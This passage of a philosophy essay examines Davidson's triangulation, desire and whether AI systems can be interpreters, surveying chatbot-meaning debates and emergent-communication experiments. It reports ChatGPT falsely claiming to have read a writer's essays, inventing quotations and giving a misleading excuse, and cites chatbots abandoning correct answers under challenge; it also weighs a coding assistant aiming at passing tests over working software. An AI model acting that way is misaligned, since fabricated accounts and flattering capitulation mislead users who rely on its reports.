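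Ludwig can describe Myers's player by giving winning no value of its own. Fair play is then worth 4.8 and unnerving play 0.6, and fair play remains worth more however little she values skill. Myers expects this reply and thinks the worry will come back. Suppose the player could also improve by bullying a stronger player into giving her lessons. If she simply wants the skill, she should see something in favour of the bullying, but she may see nothing. A follower of Hume could explain this by adding another desire, but Myers doesn't think he can keep adding desires forever.

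Ludwig can stop the regress, because decision theory allows the value of a win to depend on how it comes about. In Jeffrey's theory, desirabilities belong to whole sentences, so "I win by playing fairly" can have a high value and "I win by unnerving my opponent" none. Myers could fairly complain that this describes the player's preference without explaining it, while his own account explains it by her belief about what winning is good for. Ludwig could reply that explanations of what people want have to stop somewhere, and that a preference is as good a place to stop as a belief about reasons.

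It would be hard to settle this by watching the chess player. If she decided that skill at chess was worthless and lost interest in winning, Myers would say that her desire had followed her belief. Ludwig could say that she had stopped wanting the skill and was expressing that change when she called it worthless. If she still wanted to win, Myers could count this as one of the unruly desires his account allows. So the example shows that Myers's account is possible, but not that we need it.

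### Whether each desire contains a judgement

Hurley (2020), in *Davidson’s Debt to Anscombe*, agrees with Myers that Davidson rejected Hume's picture of desire but thinks Myers is wrong about how normative beliefs relate to desires. Hurley reads Davidson as following Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher whose work on intention Davidson often cited. On this reading, when someone wants to improve the taste of a stew, the judgement that improving it is desirable is part of that particular desire. Myers says only that a person's desires as a whole tend to follow her judgements.

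Davidson wrote in 1978 that every pro-attitude can be expressed in a value judgement, at least an implicit one. Ludwig and Hurley both quote this to support their readings. Ludwig takes it to mean that people who call something desirable are expressing a desire, much as people who say "Snow is white" are expressing a belief. Hurley takes it to mean that the value judgement spells out something the desire already contained. Myers concedes that the passage is awkward for him. His best evidence is that Davidson applied triangulation to values, which would have been a bad mistake if Davidson had held Hume's view of desire. That is a reason to think Davidson's argument required a different view, but he may not have held one.

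Hurley's reading also changes what triangulation on values would involve. In judging that it would be good to improve the stew, the cook considers the world she shares with other people and the reasons they have for wanting to change it. Hurley thinks this is enough for triangulation, and that Davidson did not need normative properties for people to respond to. Myers replies that people can influence one another's desires without triangulating. He contrasts triangulation with the philosopher Gilbert Harman's idea that people often settle their values by a kind of implicit bargaining. Two flatmates might each give way a little until they agree on how clean to keep the kitchen, even though there is no correct standard of cleanliness that both are trying to find.

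Myers is right that this process differs from the dispute over the blackberry bush, in which one picker could be wrong about the path. But the flatmates end up with new desires, and each knows what the other wants. If most of our values came about this way, interaction would have changed what we want without giving our desires any standard of correctness beyond the agreement.

### What a goal would inherit

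Suppose Davidson's unified theory is right about where desires get their content, and Ludwig is right that the objects of desires don't cause them. Then a desire is about whatever the sentence that expresses it is about, and that sentence gets its meaning from the speaker's beliefs and their causes. If Verheggen is also right, the speaker can have those beliefs only because she has talked with other people about things they could all see. Goals would then depend on interaction only because the concepts in them do.

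Two programmers could argue for years about what it takes for software to work and end up agreeing on every case, including programs that pass all their tests and then crash. One might still want the software to work, while the other wants it to pass the tests so that he can go home. Their arguments would give both of them the concept of working software, as distinct from software that passes its tests, but would not determine which of the two either of them wants.

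The same would hold for a coding assistant, if it has beliefs at all. If nothing in its past or present distinguished working software from software that passes its tests, it couldn't have one as its goal rather than the other. Disputes with users or trainers might supply the distinction, which on Davidson's view would be constitutive narrowing. But the disputes would only make it possible to have either goal. To find out which one the assistant had, an interpreter would have to ask whether it would rather have "The software works" or "The software passes its tests" be true when the two conflict, as they do when a test contains an error. Davidson's interpreter starts from preferences like this one, and she can't predict them from triangulation.

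Myers would say that interaction does more. If triangulation makes most of a creature's beliefs about reasons true, and its desires as a whole respond to those beliefs, then a creature that has talked with us enough will tend to want what it has reason to want. But this tendency holds only for its desires as a whole, so any one goal could still be an exception, like the yen to drink paint. And if Ludwig's islanders are possible, a creature could understand us very well without caring about most of what we care about.

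At the other extreme, if a thermostat has no beliefs, its goal can't get concepts from them, and this account of content can't determine whether the thermostat aims at a warm room or a warm sensor. So before we can say that talking with people settles what an AI system's goals could be about, we need to know whether the system has beliefs that could supply concepts for its goals, and whether it can take part in the kind of conversation that is supposed to give beliefs their content.

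## Whether an AI system can be one of the two interpreters

### Davidson on Turing's test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence. An interrogator types questions to a hidden person and a hidden computer, and the computer passes if she can't tell which is which. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), leading language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test. Davidson argued in "Turing's Test" (1990) that passing would not show that a computer was thinking.

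Davidson first simplified Turing's test so that the interrogator questions a single machine and decides whether it is thinking. The result then no longer depends on how well the machine imitates a person, which it can do by trickery. Akoğlan (2024), in *Language, Thought and Turing*, recounts that a program called PC Therapist convinced five of the ten judges at a 1991 contest that it was human. Its whimsical replies made its incoherence look like playfulness.

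Davidson held that if the machine's replies were in good English and fit the questions, the interrogator would have adequate reason to believe that thought had produced them. But the thought might be someone else's. A programmer could have connected the words with things herself, then given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. In that case the interrogator would be right to read the replies as English, but the machine would mean nothing by them.

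More typed questions would not help, because the interrogator can't see how the machine's words are connected with the world. Davidson had no objection to judging a mind from the outside, but he thought the test hid too much of what an observer could otherwise see. He therefore changed the test again, putting the machine in view so that the interrogator could watch it respond to things she could also see.

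An interpreter would also need to know about the machine's past. Suppose the machine has a camera and a program that makes it answer "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Somebody's knowledge of dogs went into the program, but Davidson held that a machine that had never encountered a dog could not mean dog by "dog". He compared it to a person who has met only "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but are a different kind of animal. That person would call a dog a "dog", as we do, but she would be mistaken, because her word is about cogs. We can usually assume that people learned their words in the ordinary way. With a computer, somebody has to tell us its history, or we have to watch it long enough to see some of that history ourselves.

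Davidson allowed that a machine could think. In a companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", he wrote that it would make no difference if a thinker were made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice, or if people had built it. But he thought the computers he knew lacked breadth as well as a history. In his view, a chess computer did not want to win, because wanting to win takes a general idea of winning and other desires that could compete with it. A computer could give a flight's departure time from Turin without knowing what a flight was. Current models can discuss flights and Turin at length, so lack of breadth is a much weaker objection to them. Davidson could still ask whether they connect those words with anything except other words.

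### Kuczynski's objection

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees that passing the Turing test would not in itself make a machine a thinker, but he rejects Davidson's reason. He accepts that nobody can think about Socrates without some causal connection to him, so a brain in a vat could not think about Socrates. But it could still dream and do mathematics. Kuczynski concludes that a machine without the right causal connections would lack certain concepts but might still be able to think.

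A follower of Davidson could answer that every concept depends on such connections, so a machine with none would have no concepts. Kuczynski doubts this, because a leg is whatever does a certain job for a creature, and the brain could have the concept of a leg if it knew what legs do. "Working software" looks like a concept of the same kind. If he is right, a system might be able to aim at working software without having dealt with any.

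Kuczynski's main support for this is the intuition that a disembodied copy of Einstein's brain would obviously be intelligent. Verheggen would resist that intuition, as she does with Ludwig's Robin. Kuczynski also doesn't explain what would make the brain's concept a concept of a leg rather than, for example, of anything that holds a creature up. This is the aspect problem again, and knowing more about functions would not solve it if the brain's concepts of functions were equally unsettled.

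Kuczynski imagines a robot copy of a man called John. He notes that the robot's builders knew about Plato and water, so their ability to think about these things might have passed into the robot. He avoids this complication by supposing that a sandstorm assembled the robot by chance. We can't avoid it that way for a language model, because people wrote most of the text that developers trained it on.

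### Three conditions for taking part

We can draw three conditions from Davidson and Verheggen for an AI system to be one of the two interpreters. The system and its partner have to respond to the same thing. They also have to respond to each other's responses. Finally, the system has to grasp that either of them could be wrong.

Quandt (2022), in *AI in society*, proposes triangulation as a model for teams of people and machines. He combines the first two conditions in the idea of "convergent cause", on which each agent responds both to an object and to the other agent's response to it. It helps to number the turns, so that no response has to cause something that came before it. If *O* is the object, and *P*ₙ and *M*ₙ are the person's and the machine's responses at turn *n*, then:

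> *P*ₙ₊₁ depends on *O* and *M*ₙ
>
> *M*ₙ₊₁ depends on *O* and *P*ₙ

Quandt thinks this idea has the advantage of allowing for degrees, so we can ask how far a machine takes part without first deciding whether it is truly intelligent. But two lionesses hunting a gazelle already meet both conditions, and Quandt, like Davidson, thinks that concepts also require language and the possibility of misapplying a word.

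### A chatbot that has only text

Suppose a user tells a text-only chatbot that her kettle switches off before the water boils. The chatbot suggests limescale. She looks inside, finds none and says so. Her second message depends on both the kettle and the chatbot's suggestion, as convergent cause requires. But the kettle can affect the chatbot's next reply only through what she types:

> *M*ₙ₊₁ depends on *P*ₙ, and *P*ₙ depends on *O*

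If she had typed the same words about a kettle full of limescale, the chatbot would have had the same information. A friend in the kitchen could have looked inside the kettle and disagreed with her.

The nearest cause shared by her next message and the chatbot's next reply is the text on the screen. The rule of the nearest mutual cause therefore implies that they are talking about the text, but we already have reason to reject that rule from Ludwig's example of the television viewers. Two people on the telephone can discuss a kettle that only one of them can see. But Davidson would say they can do this because each has previously talked with other people about things in view, and a chatbot that has only ever exchanged text has not.

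*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) describes a conversation in which the shared object was missing. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked for help choosing some to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, but it praised them and quoted lines she had not written. When she objected, it apologized and gave an explanation that was also misleading. Its replies depended closely on what she typed but not on the content of her essays.

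A typed conversation can have a shared object if it is about the text itself. For example, a user can paste in a poem and argue with the chatbot about whether a line has ten syllables. The user and the chatbot still receive the poem in different forms. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) point out that software first cuts the text into pieces called tokens, which are often only parts of words, and gives the model a number for each. This need not prevent the user and the chatbot from responding to the same poem. Davidson thought that blind and sighted people can perceive the same things, so a shared object does not require identical sense organs.

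### Agents with tools, and robots

Many assistants now accept images and can run programs. Suppose a user and an agent are working on a program when it crashes. The user sees its window disappear, and the agent receives an error message. If the user blames the network and the agent replies that a file is missing, each is responding to the crash and to the other's diagnosis. They satisfy the first two conditions, and neither has to rely on the other's report of the crash. A photograph of a kettle would make the agent more dependent on the user, because the user chose what to photograph and the agent can't look at the other side of the kettle.

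The third condition is harder to check. Montminy's dog adjusts when it finds its bowl empty, but it need not have any idea that it was mistaken. The same could be true of an agent that changes the program, sees it crash again and tries something else.

Looking inside the model would help only partly. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers might find out whether an error comes from a false internal representation. Suppose a model wrongly produces a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to detect from the model's internal activity whether the model has classed the subject as singular or plural. If the probe reads "plural", and changing that activity to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably made the error because it had misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner add that we first need a theory of what the activity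 is supposed to represent. Even if the model had misrepresented something, it might not grasp that it could be wrong.

How a system responds to disagreement may be better evidence of whether it can be an interpreter. Verheggen thinks two people can settle a dispute objectively because neither alone decides who is right. But Stone and Stojnić cite a 2024 study that found chatbots often abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. If a chatbot always gave way, the user alone would decide what was correct, just as the solitaire does. Newer systems may give way less often, and an agent that can run the program again has evidence besides the user's opinion. Verheggen's account requires a partner that can tell a good objection from a bad one, so a system that never gave way would not qualify either.

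A robot with cameras can look at the kettle and follow a person's pointing hand, so it could meet the first two conditions for ordinary objects. A body alone does not meet the third. Quandt gives the example of an automated vacuum cleaner that encounters dirt all day. Even if its designers made it report "dirt", it would not distinguish soil from crumbs or fur, and he doubts that better sensors would give it the concept of dirt. If the robot also had a language model, it might tell crumbs from fur and argue about which was on the carpet. That would bring it much closer to the machine that Davidson wanted the interrogator to watch, but we would still have to ask whether it had learned from its encounters with things.

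In *Davidson's Triangulation and Artificial Intelligence*, Astapova-Vyazmina (2026) gives history the most weight. She compares language models to Swampman and warns that without a causal history in a shared world they risk remaining "semantic zombies". She argues that a system needs something like sensory contact with objects and the ability to pick them out in a space it shares with people.

One of her examples is less convincing. She imagines that Davidson and his friends greet each other with "Good evening" in the morning, as a joke. She thinks a language model would need someone to explain the joke, whereas a person would understand it immediately. But she also says that a new friend would be surprised by the greeting until the others explained it, so needing an explanation doesn't distinguish the model from a person.

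### Whether a partner could supply the standard

Perhaps an AI system doesn't need to grasp error if its partner does. Verheggen once considered a similar view, that someone without the concept of objectivity could still have a language because another person fixed the meanings of her words. Suppose a child calls a packing crate a table and doesn't understand that this could be wrong. Her teacher does understand, and on this view the teacher's corrections could make the child's word mean table. Trainers or users might fix the meanings of an AI system's words in the same way.

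Verheggen now rejects this view. She writes that if the speaker herself can't tell correct uses of her words from incorrect ones, "we cannot really distinguish her from an automaton". How the speaker draws this distinction determines what her words mean, and nobody else can draw it for her.

This objection is strong against the view as an account of human speakers, because we don't think people are automata, but weaker against applying the view to AI systems, which may be automata. If a system is an automaton, a partner could give meaning to its words without giving it any thoughts, much as the programmer does in Davidson's example.

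A partner's standard would also do less to determine what a goal is about than what a word means. A user who counts a crashing program as a failure is applying her own standard to the assistant's work. We can use that standard to say what the assistant should have produced, just as we can use the manufacturer's intentions to say that a thermostat should keep a room warm. It doesn't follow that the assistant was trying to produce working software.

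### Borrowing reference from the people who wrote the text

The people who wrote a model's training text had seen kettles, dogs and tables. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words can refer to things because those people's words did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate the argument with the example of Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she has heard nothing else about him.

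Kripke explained how a name refers to its bearer by a chain of speakers who pass the name on, starting with people who knew the bearer. Mandelkern and Linzen think that words in training text already have such histories, so a model can use "Peano" to refer to Peano if the model belongs to the community that uses the name.

Kripke added the condition that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person or thing. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that language models have such intentions. Millière and Buckner set out several replies. Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build models to reproduce the patterns of use in their training text. Pepp goes further and argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference without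 any intention.

Other philosophers accept that a model's words can be about things but want a different explanation. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the model's uses of names are connected to human chains of communication, but allows that its output can have a derivative kind of meaning. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this connection but thinks it doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. He suggests that training converts the relations between words in human language into numerical relations inside the model, and that this may give models a derivative form of reference without human understanding.

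Davidson held that a speaker's history must lead back "directly or indirectly" to conversations about things in view. In 1990 he also wrote that a thought about stars or squid must "somehow" trace back to examples of them. These words seem loose enough to include a language model, since its training text includes writing by people who saw squid. But Davidson went on to say that an artefact can't think unless it has learned from causal interactions with the world. He had already doubted that a computer could know about dogs just because somebody's knowledge of dogs had played a part in its history.

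Verheggen's account helps explain why a long chain might not be enough. It requires the speaker to have taken part in some of the conversations herself. Lucy borrows the name "Peano", but she learned many simpler words by talking with people about things around her. A text-only model would have to borrow all its words at once. Stevan Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

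Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that a word's history in the community determines its meaning, whatever the speaker's own history. Davidson could not easily accept this, because he denied that the community's definition of "arthritis" determined what Burge's patient meant. If a community can't settle what one word means for a competent speaker, it is hard to see how it could settle what every word means for a system with no meanings of its own.

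A model's words might instead be about a world of its own. Beatrice Fazi argues that language models construct self-enclosed worlds through a kind of synthesis. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses Davidson's criticism of the idea of separate conceptual schemes to question whether such worlds, detached from shared human experience, make sense.

An agent that has dealt with files and crashes alongside users may be better placed to be an interpreter than a text-only model. If those dealings could give some of its words meaning directly, it might acquire the meanings of other words indirectly, as people do. If Sultanescu is right that words get definite meanings only together, the agent would need more than a few words.

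Borrowing also leaves some names unexplained. Lederman and Mahowald, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, point out that models seem able to coin names, for example for part of a picture they have made from keyboard characters. No chain of earlier speakers connects the new name with that part. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we can credit a model with the intention to name something if this best explains its behaviour. Triangulation is another possible explanation. The user and the model both have access to the picture, so they can try out the name, disagree about which part it covers and then agree. But if Verheggen is right, this would work only if the model could already grasp that one of them might be mistaken.

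### Whether chatbot output means anything

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute about chatbot output as a choice between three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. Chatbots must have intentions to communicate for their output to be meaningful.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. To support the second, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the kind used in sports and assumes she means that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, what she said depends on what she intended, not on the interpretation that would have made it true.

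Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the third claim by looking at how models work. The token for "bat" gets the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about. Developers also train models from start to finish to predict tokens, so they conclude that any beliefs a model had would be about statistical relations between tokens. On their view, a chatbot's beliefs would be about the text even when the user was talking about her kettle.

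Millière and Buckner give reasons to doubt both of these points. A model starts with a generic code for each token but revises it, layer by layer, using the surrounding text, so it can connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". A model could therefore distinguish the two kinds of bat when the context does. They also regard it as a fallacy to conclude that, because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. This removes one reason for thinking that models have beliefs only about tokens, but it doesn't show that they have beliefs about bats.

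Stone and Stojnić accept the third claim and reject the second. They imagine a doctor who wants Mary to have her medication at six and thinks she is in Room 9. He looks at his watch, points at the room and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped at four, an hour ago. If the nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, she can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions. Stone and Stojnić conclude that words can have a public meaning that differs from what the speaker had in mind.

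The doctor's case suggests that public meaning can override intention, while Sita's suggests the opposite. Neither settles the question for chatbots, because the doctor and Sita both intended to communicate something. Stone and Stojnić have a better argument based on how people criticize chatbots. If we say that ChatGPT misquoted Guinzburg, we treat its output as a claim about her essays, and a meaningless string could not misquote anyone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the output only seems meaningful, and they hold that people can still learn true things from it. Stone and Stojnić find this way of talking cumbersome and worry that it would make all meaning, including that of human speech, exist only in the audience's interpretation.

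In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, so they would reject the claim that chatbots have no intentions. *Technohybridism* (2026) leaves open whether chatbot output has content of its own and examines how a community's use of words changes when people take that output to be meaningful. A conversation with a chatbot could change what the user means by a word even if the chatbot meant nothing by it.

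The dispute about output matters less for triangulation than it seems to. Stone and Stojnić say they are not asking whether Anthropic's assistant Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it outputs that sentence. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also recommends judging models by theories of what words mean rather than theories of what mental states are about. Davidson allowed that a machine's sentences could have a meaning even if the machine meant nothing by them. So if a coding assistant outputs "I want the software to work", the sentence may well be about working software, but it could still be false of the assistant.

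## Experiments on learners with and without a partner

Suppose two neural networks have exactly the same weights, although one learned with a partner and the other learned alone from recordings. They will give the same answers on every test. Davidson could still say that only the one with a partner means anything by its answers, and no test of what the networks can do would show whether he was right. Experiments can show how learners come to connect words with things, and they are also relevant to whether a partner helps determine what a learner's responses are about.

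### Infants and the speaker's gaze

*Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference* (Baldwin, 1993) tested whether infants use a speaker's attention to work out what a new word refers to. An experimenter named new toys for 48 infants aged 14 to 19 months. Sometimes the experimenter looked at and named the toy the infant was looking at, and sometimes a different one. When the experimenter named a different toy, an infant who connected each new word with whatever it was looking at would attach the word to the wrong toy.

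Half the infants then heard questions such as "Where's the peri?" and the other half heard "Where's the one you like?" or similar, so that Baldwin could check whether infants were just choosing their favourite toy. When the experimenter had named a toy that the infant was not looking at, only those aged 18 or 19 months chose the right one. Infants of 14 or 15 months did not form a stable link between word and toy even when the experimenter named the toy they were looking at.

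The older infants, the experimenter and the toy form a triangle much like the one Davidson described. But the experiment tests how children learn a word, not what gives the word its meaning. The experimenter had already decided which toy was the peri, and the infant had to find out. The aspect problem also remains, since an infant who chose the right toy could have taken "peri" to mean that toy, its shape or its colour.

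### A network that only watched

Infants start to connect some words with things at six to nine months, when they are much younger than the infants who passed Baldwin's harder test. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked how much of this a learner could do just by associating sights with words. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, covering about 1 per cent of his waking life.

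The researchers trained a network on still frames from the video, paired with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Training made the network's numerical codes for a frame and an utterance more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they had not. The network never acted, spoke or got a reply. When the researchers gave it a word and four frames, it picked the right frame 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When they trained it on shuffled data, in which frames no longer matched utterances, it scored 26.7 per cent.

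So a learner can connect many words with the right things without interacting with anyone. But this network was more like someone overhearing a conversation than a solitary learner, because the people in the video already spoke English and often talked to the child about things he could see. Vong and colleagues say its success depended partly on the child's own actions, attention and social engagement.

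Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the experiment with recordings from three children. The best networks for each child scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent on a test with 41 words. The lowest score came from recordings in which the parents often talked to each other about things out of view, and the highest from recordings in which one parent mostly played directly with the child. This suggests that interaction produces better material to learn from, though the highest score also came from many more hours of video.

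One of the 2024 network's mistakes shows what a partner could add. The child's family mostly said "hand" when he was playing in sand, and the network connected the word with sand. A child who made this mistake might hold up some sand, say "hand" and be corrected. But recordings of people talking about hands at the dinner table could also have taught the network the difference, without any correction.

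But the network's word, like the word of the child who called a packing crate a table, might have a broader meaning. If it means "hand or sand", the network made no mistake. The researchers scored the network against people's labels for the frames, so the scores can't show whether the word means "hand" or "hand or sand".

### One round of a referential game

In a referential game, two networks have to develop their own signals. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used photographs of 463 kinds of object. A round might go like this:

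1. The program picks a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a car, and makes the cat the target.
2. One network, the sender, receives both photographs with the target first. It outputs one symbol from a fixed list, for example symbol 17.
3. The other network, the receiver, gets symbol 17 and the same photographs in random order. It picks one.
4. If it picks the cat, both networks get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

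At first the symbols mean nothing and the receiver can only guess. Training reinforces choices that earned a reward, so if the sender uses symbol 17 and the receiver happens to pick the cat correctly, both become more likely to repeat those choices in similar cases. By the end of training, the receiver picked the target in at least 99 per cent of test rounds. Some senders used only two symbols, which roughly separated living things from non-living things.

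These networks resemble the two lionesses more than the two berry pickers. They respond to the same photographs and adapt to each other over many rounds, but neither can signal that the other has made a mistake.

### Partners who agree about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game and tested whether the symbols were about cats and cars. They trained some sender-receiver pairs on identical photographs and others on different photographs of the same kinds of thing, so the sender might get one dog and the receiver another. Then they replaced the photographs with random noise. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

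| Photographs in training | Score on identical photographs | Score on different photographs | Score on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The networks could communicate about images that depicted no objects. This alone would not prove that their symbols were unrelated to objects. People can call one inkblot "the bird" and another "the boat" and still mean bird by "bird".

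However, Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured how similar each network's codes were for every pair of images, and then how closely these similarities matched between networks, with 1 being a perfect match. Successful partners trained on identical photographs scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the original image data, which came from a network that could recognise objects. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original data but −0.27 in the sender's codes. For a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The symbols were therefore not tracking the kind of object in the picture.

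The sender probably compared the two images, as a person does when saying "the brighter one". When the researchers made the other noise image the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. The researchers could not say which property it was comparing.

The experiment shows that two learners can respond to a shared cause, adapt to each other and succeed together without settling on the feature of the cause that people would pick out. Verheggen would expect this of partners who can't argue about what they see. Ludwig could explain it just as well by saying the networks didn't share our sense of which things are similar. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the networks lacked both the ability to argue and our sense of similarity.

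### Different views of the same picture

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, found a way to stop networks from communicating about noise. Their receiver had to find the target among 128 pictures, so guessing would have scored 0.8 per cent. Pairs trained on identical pictures scored 43.4 per cent on noise, or 84.7 per cent if the partners used the same visual system. The researchers then trained new pairs, giving each partner its own altered version of every picture, with a different crop, colouring or blur. These pairs scored 0.8 per cent on noise but still over 80 per cent on ordinary photographs.

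Giving partners different versions of a picture resembles Davidson's surveying analogy, in which the two sightings have to come from different places. The partners can't rely on details that only one of them receives.

However, the different views may have mattered more than the partner. Dessì and colleagues also tested SimCLR, an existing method that trains a single network to match two altered versions of the same picture without sending symbols. When they turned its codes into symbols and had it play the game, it scored 56.9 per cent on photographs and 0.8 per cent on noise. It was worse at the game, which it had not trained for, but it too had learned to match pictures without learning a code that worked on noise.

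Davidson thought a lone animal would need someone else to decide which of its responses counted as the same. In SimCLR, researchers similarly decided which changes left a picture "the same". But they made the same decision for the learners with partners, so having a partner did not remove the need for it.

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, confirmed with a newer vision model that partners' codes become more like each other's while drifting away from the images. They prevented the drift by adding a penalty to training:

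> penalty = (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) + (1 − *c*)

Here *a* measures how well the sender's codes match the receiver's, and *b* and *c* measure how well each network's codes match the original image data. Rewarding agreement alone would raise only *a*, and two networks can agree even when their codes no longer match the images. With the full penalty, the partners communicated just as well and their codes stayed close to the images. But that connection came from the penalty the researchers imposed, not from the networks' interaction.

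### Adding a third agent

More recent experiments show that two agents can coordinate perfectly while using their signals differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) put two agents in separate rooms. One agent sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The other receives the signal and opens or closes a switch. They take turns at the two roles, and neither sees what the other sees or does. In one version, they earn a reward if the receiver opens the switch for red or closes it for green, but they have to discover this by trial and error.

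Every pair learned to earn the full reward. But in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, the two agents used the signals in opposite ways. For example, they might use the signal "x" like this:

| | Sends "x" when the light is | On receiving "x" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Red | Closes the switch |
| Agent B | Green | Opens the switch |

When A sees red and sends "x", B correctly opens the switch. When B sees green and sends "x", A correctly closes it. Nothing goes wrong, so neither agent has a reason to change.

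Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding. Davidson might have disagreed, because he thought two people could understand each other while speaking different languages. On that view, "x" means red when A uses it and green when B uses it, and each responds correctly to the other's language. There would be a mistake only if A assumed that B also used "x" to mean red, and concluded that closing the switch was the right response to red.

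When A and B use the signals in opposite ways, a third agent who joins them can't respond correctly to "x" from both, because agents in this experiment do not keep track of who sent a signal. Groups that started with such a pair generally failed to recover, even after another 10,000 rounds.

Groups that started with three agents, all of whom dealt with one another, almost always ended up with the same usage. We can see why by supposing that A sends "x" for red:

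1. B and C both receive signals from A, so both must learn to open the switch for "x".
2. B and C also send signals to each other, so each must use "x" for red.
3. A receives signals from them, so A must open the switch for "x" too.

If B and C never interact, the second step fails, and the researchers found that opposite usages came back. Opposite usages also came back among four agents when the researchers split them into two groups and allowed signals only between the groups. The outcome therefore depended on which agents interacted with each other, not just on how many there were.

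Other experiments suggest that a third agent matters more than a large population. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents developed signals while foraging together, and their languages became almost fully interchangeable once there were more than two agents. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) found that simply adding more agents did not consistently improve the language.

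Even if all three agents use "x" in the same way, it could mean "the light is red" or "open the switch". The two always go together in this game, so adding a fourth or fifth agent would not separate them, but a more varied task could. If the receiver sometimes had to paint a card the colour of the light, only "the light is red" would be useful for painting. The agents would then learn to treat the two meanings differently, which is causal narrowing.

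### Partners who already have a language

People can also connect a network's signals with ordinary objects by teaching it the objects' names. Lazaridou and colleagues alternated rounds of the game with lessons in which the sender learned the usual labels for photographs. They then showed people new pairs of pictures, each with the word the sender had chosen. People picked the right picture 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For one pair, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw that pair chose correctly. The labels had made the sender's signals easier to understand for people who never played with it during training.

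Language models learn a huge vocabulary from human writing, so researchers often test them on tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes and have no standard names. One person might first describe a figure as someone kneeling with their arms out, and after a few rounds both partners just say "the kneeler". *TRACE* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of people improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds, while pairs of AI models did not develop comparable conventions.

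Jones and colleagues' *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports a different result. Pairs of AI systems improved, as did pairs of people, and both came to use more consistent descriptions. But pairs of a person and an AI system did badly, even when the researchers told the model to use shorter, more humanlike descriptions. A human partner therefore does not automatically bring a model's usage into line with ours. However, the partners could not discuss their choices and only learned which figure the other had picked or meant.

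Two AI systems may also agree because they were already alike. If both would call a figure "the bird" at first sight, they can understand each other without a shared history, just as Robin and Friday could talk as soon as they met. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) tested this by comparing real pairs of model agents with artificial pairs whose members had done the same task, but not with each other. It concluded that the agents succeeded without forming agreements specific to their partner.

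Agents can form new conventions when they have a strong reason to. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents treated a cube-shaped alien called the Veyru. One agent could observe its symptoms and act on it, and the other had the treatment instructions. The researchers used a fictional patient because models had relied on their existing medical knowledge instead of communicating.

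The agents used English when they could send 2,000 characters per round. When they could send only 150 but could discuss their performance freely between rounds, agents running on the stronger models invented codes. One pair used "@L12gA" to mean that a gentle tone should be sounded at all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Without the discussions, the agents generally failed under the 150-character limit. The weaker models did not develop codes even with discussions.

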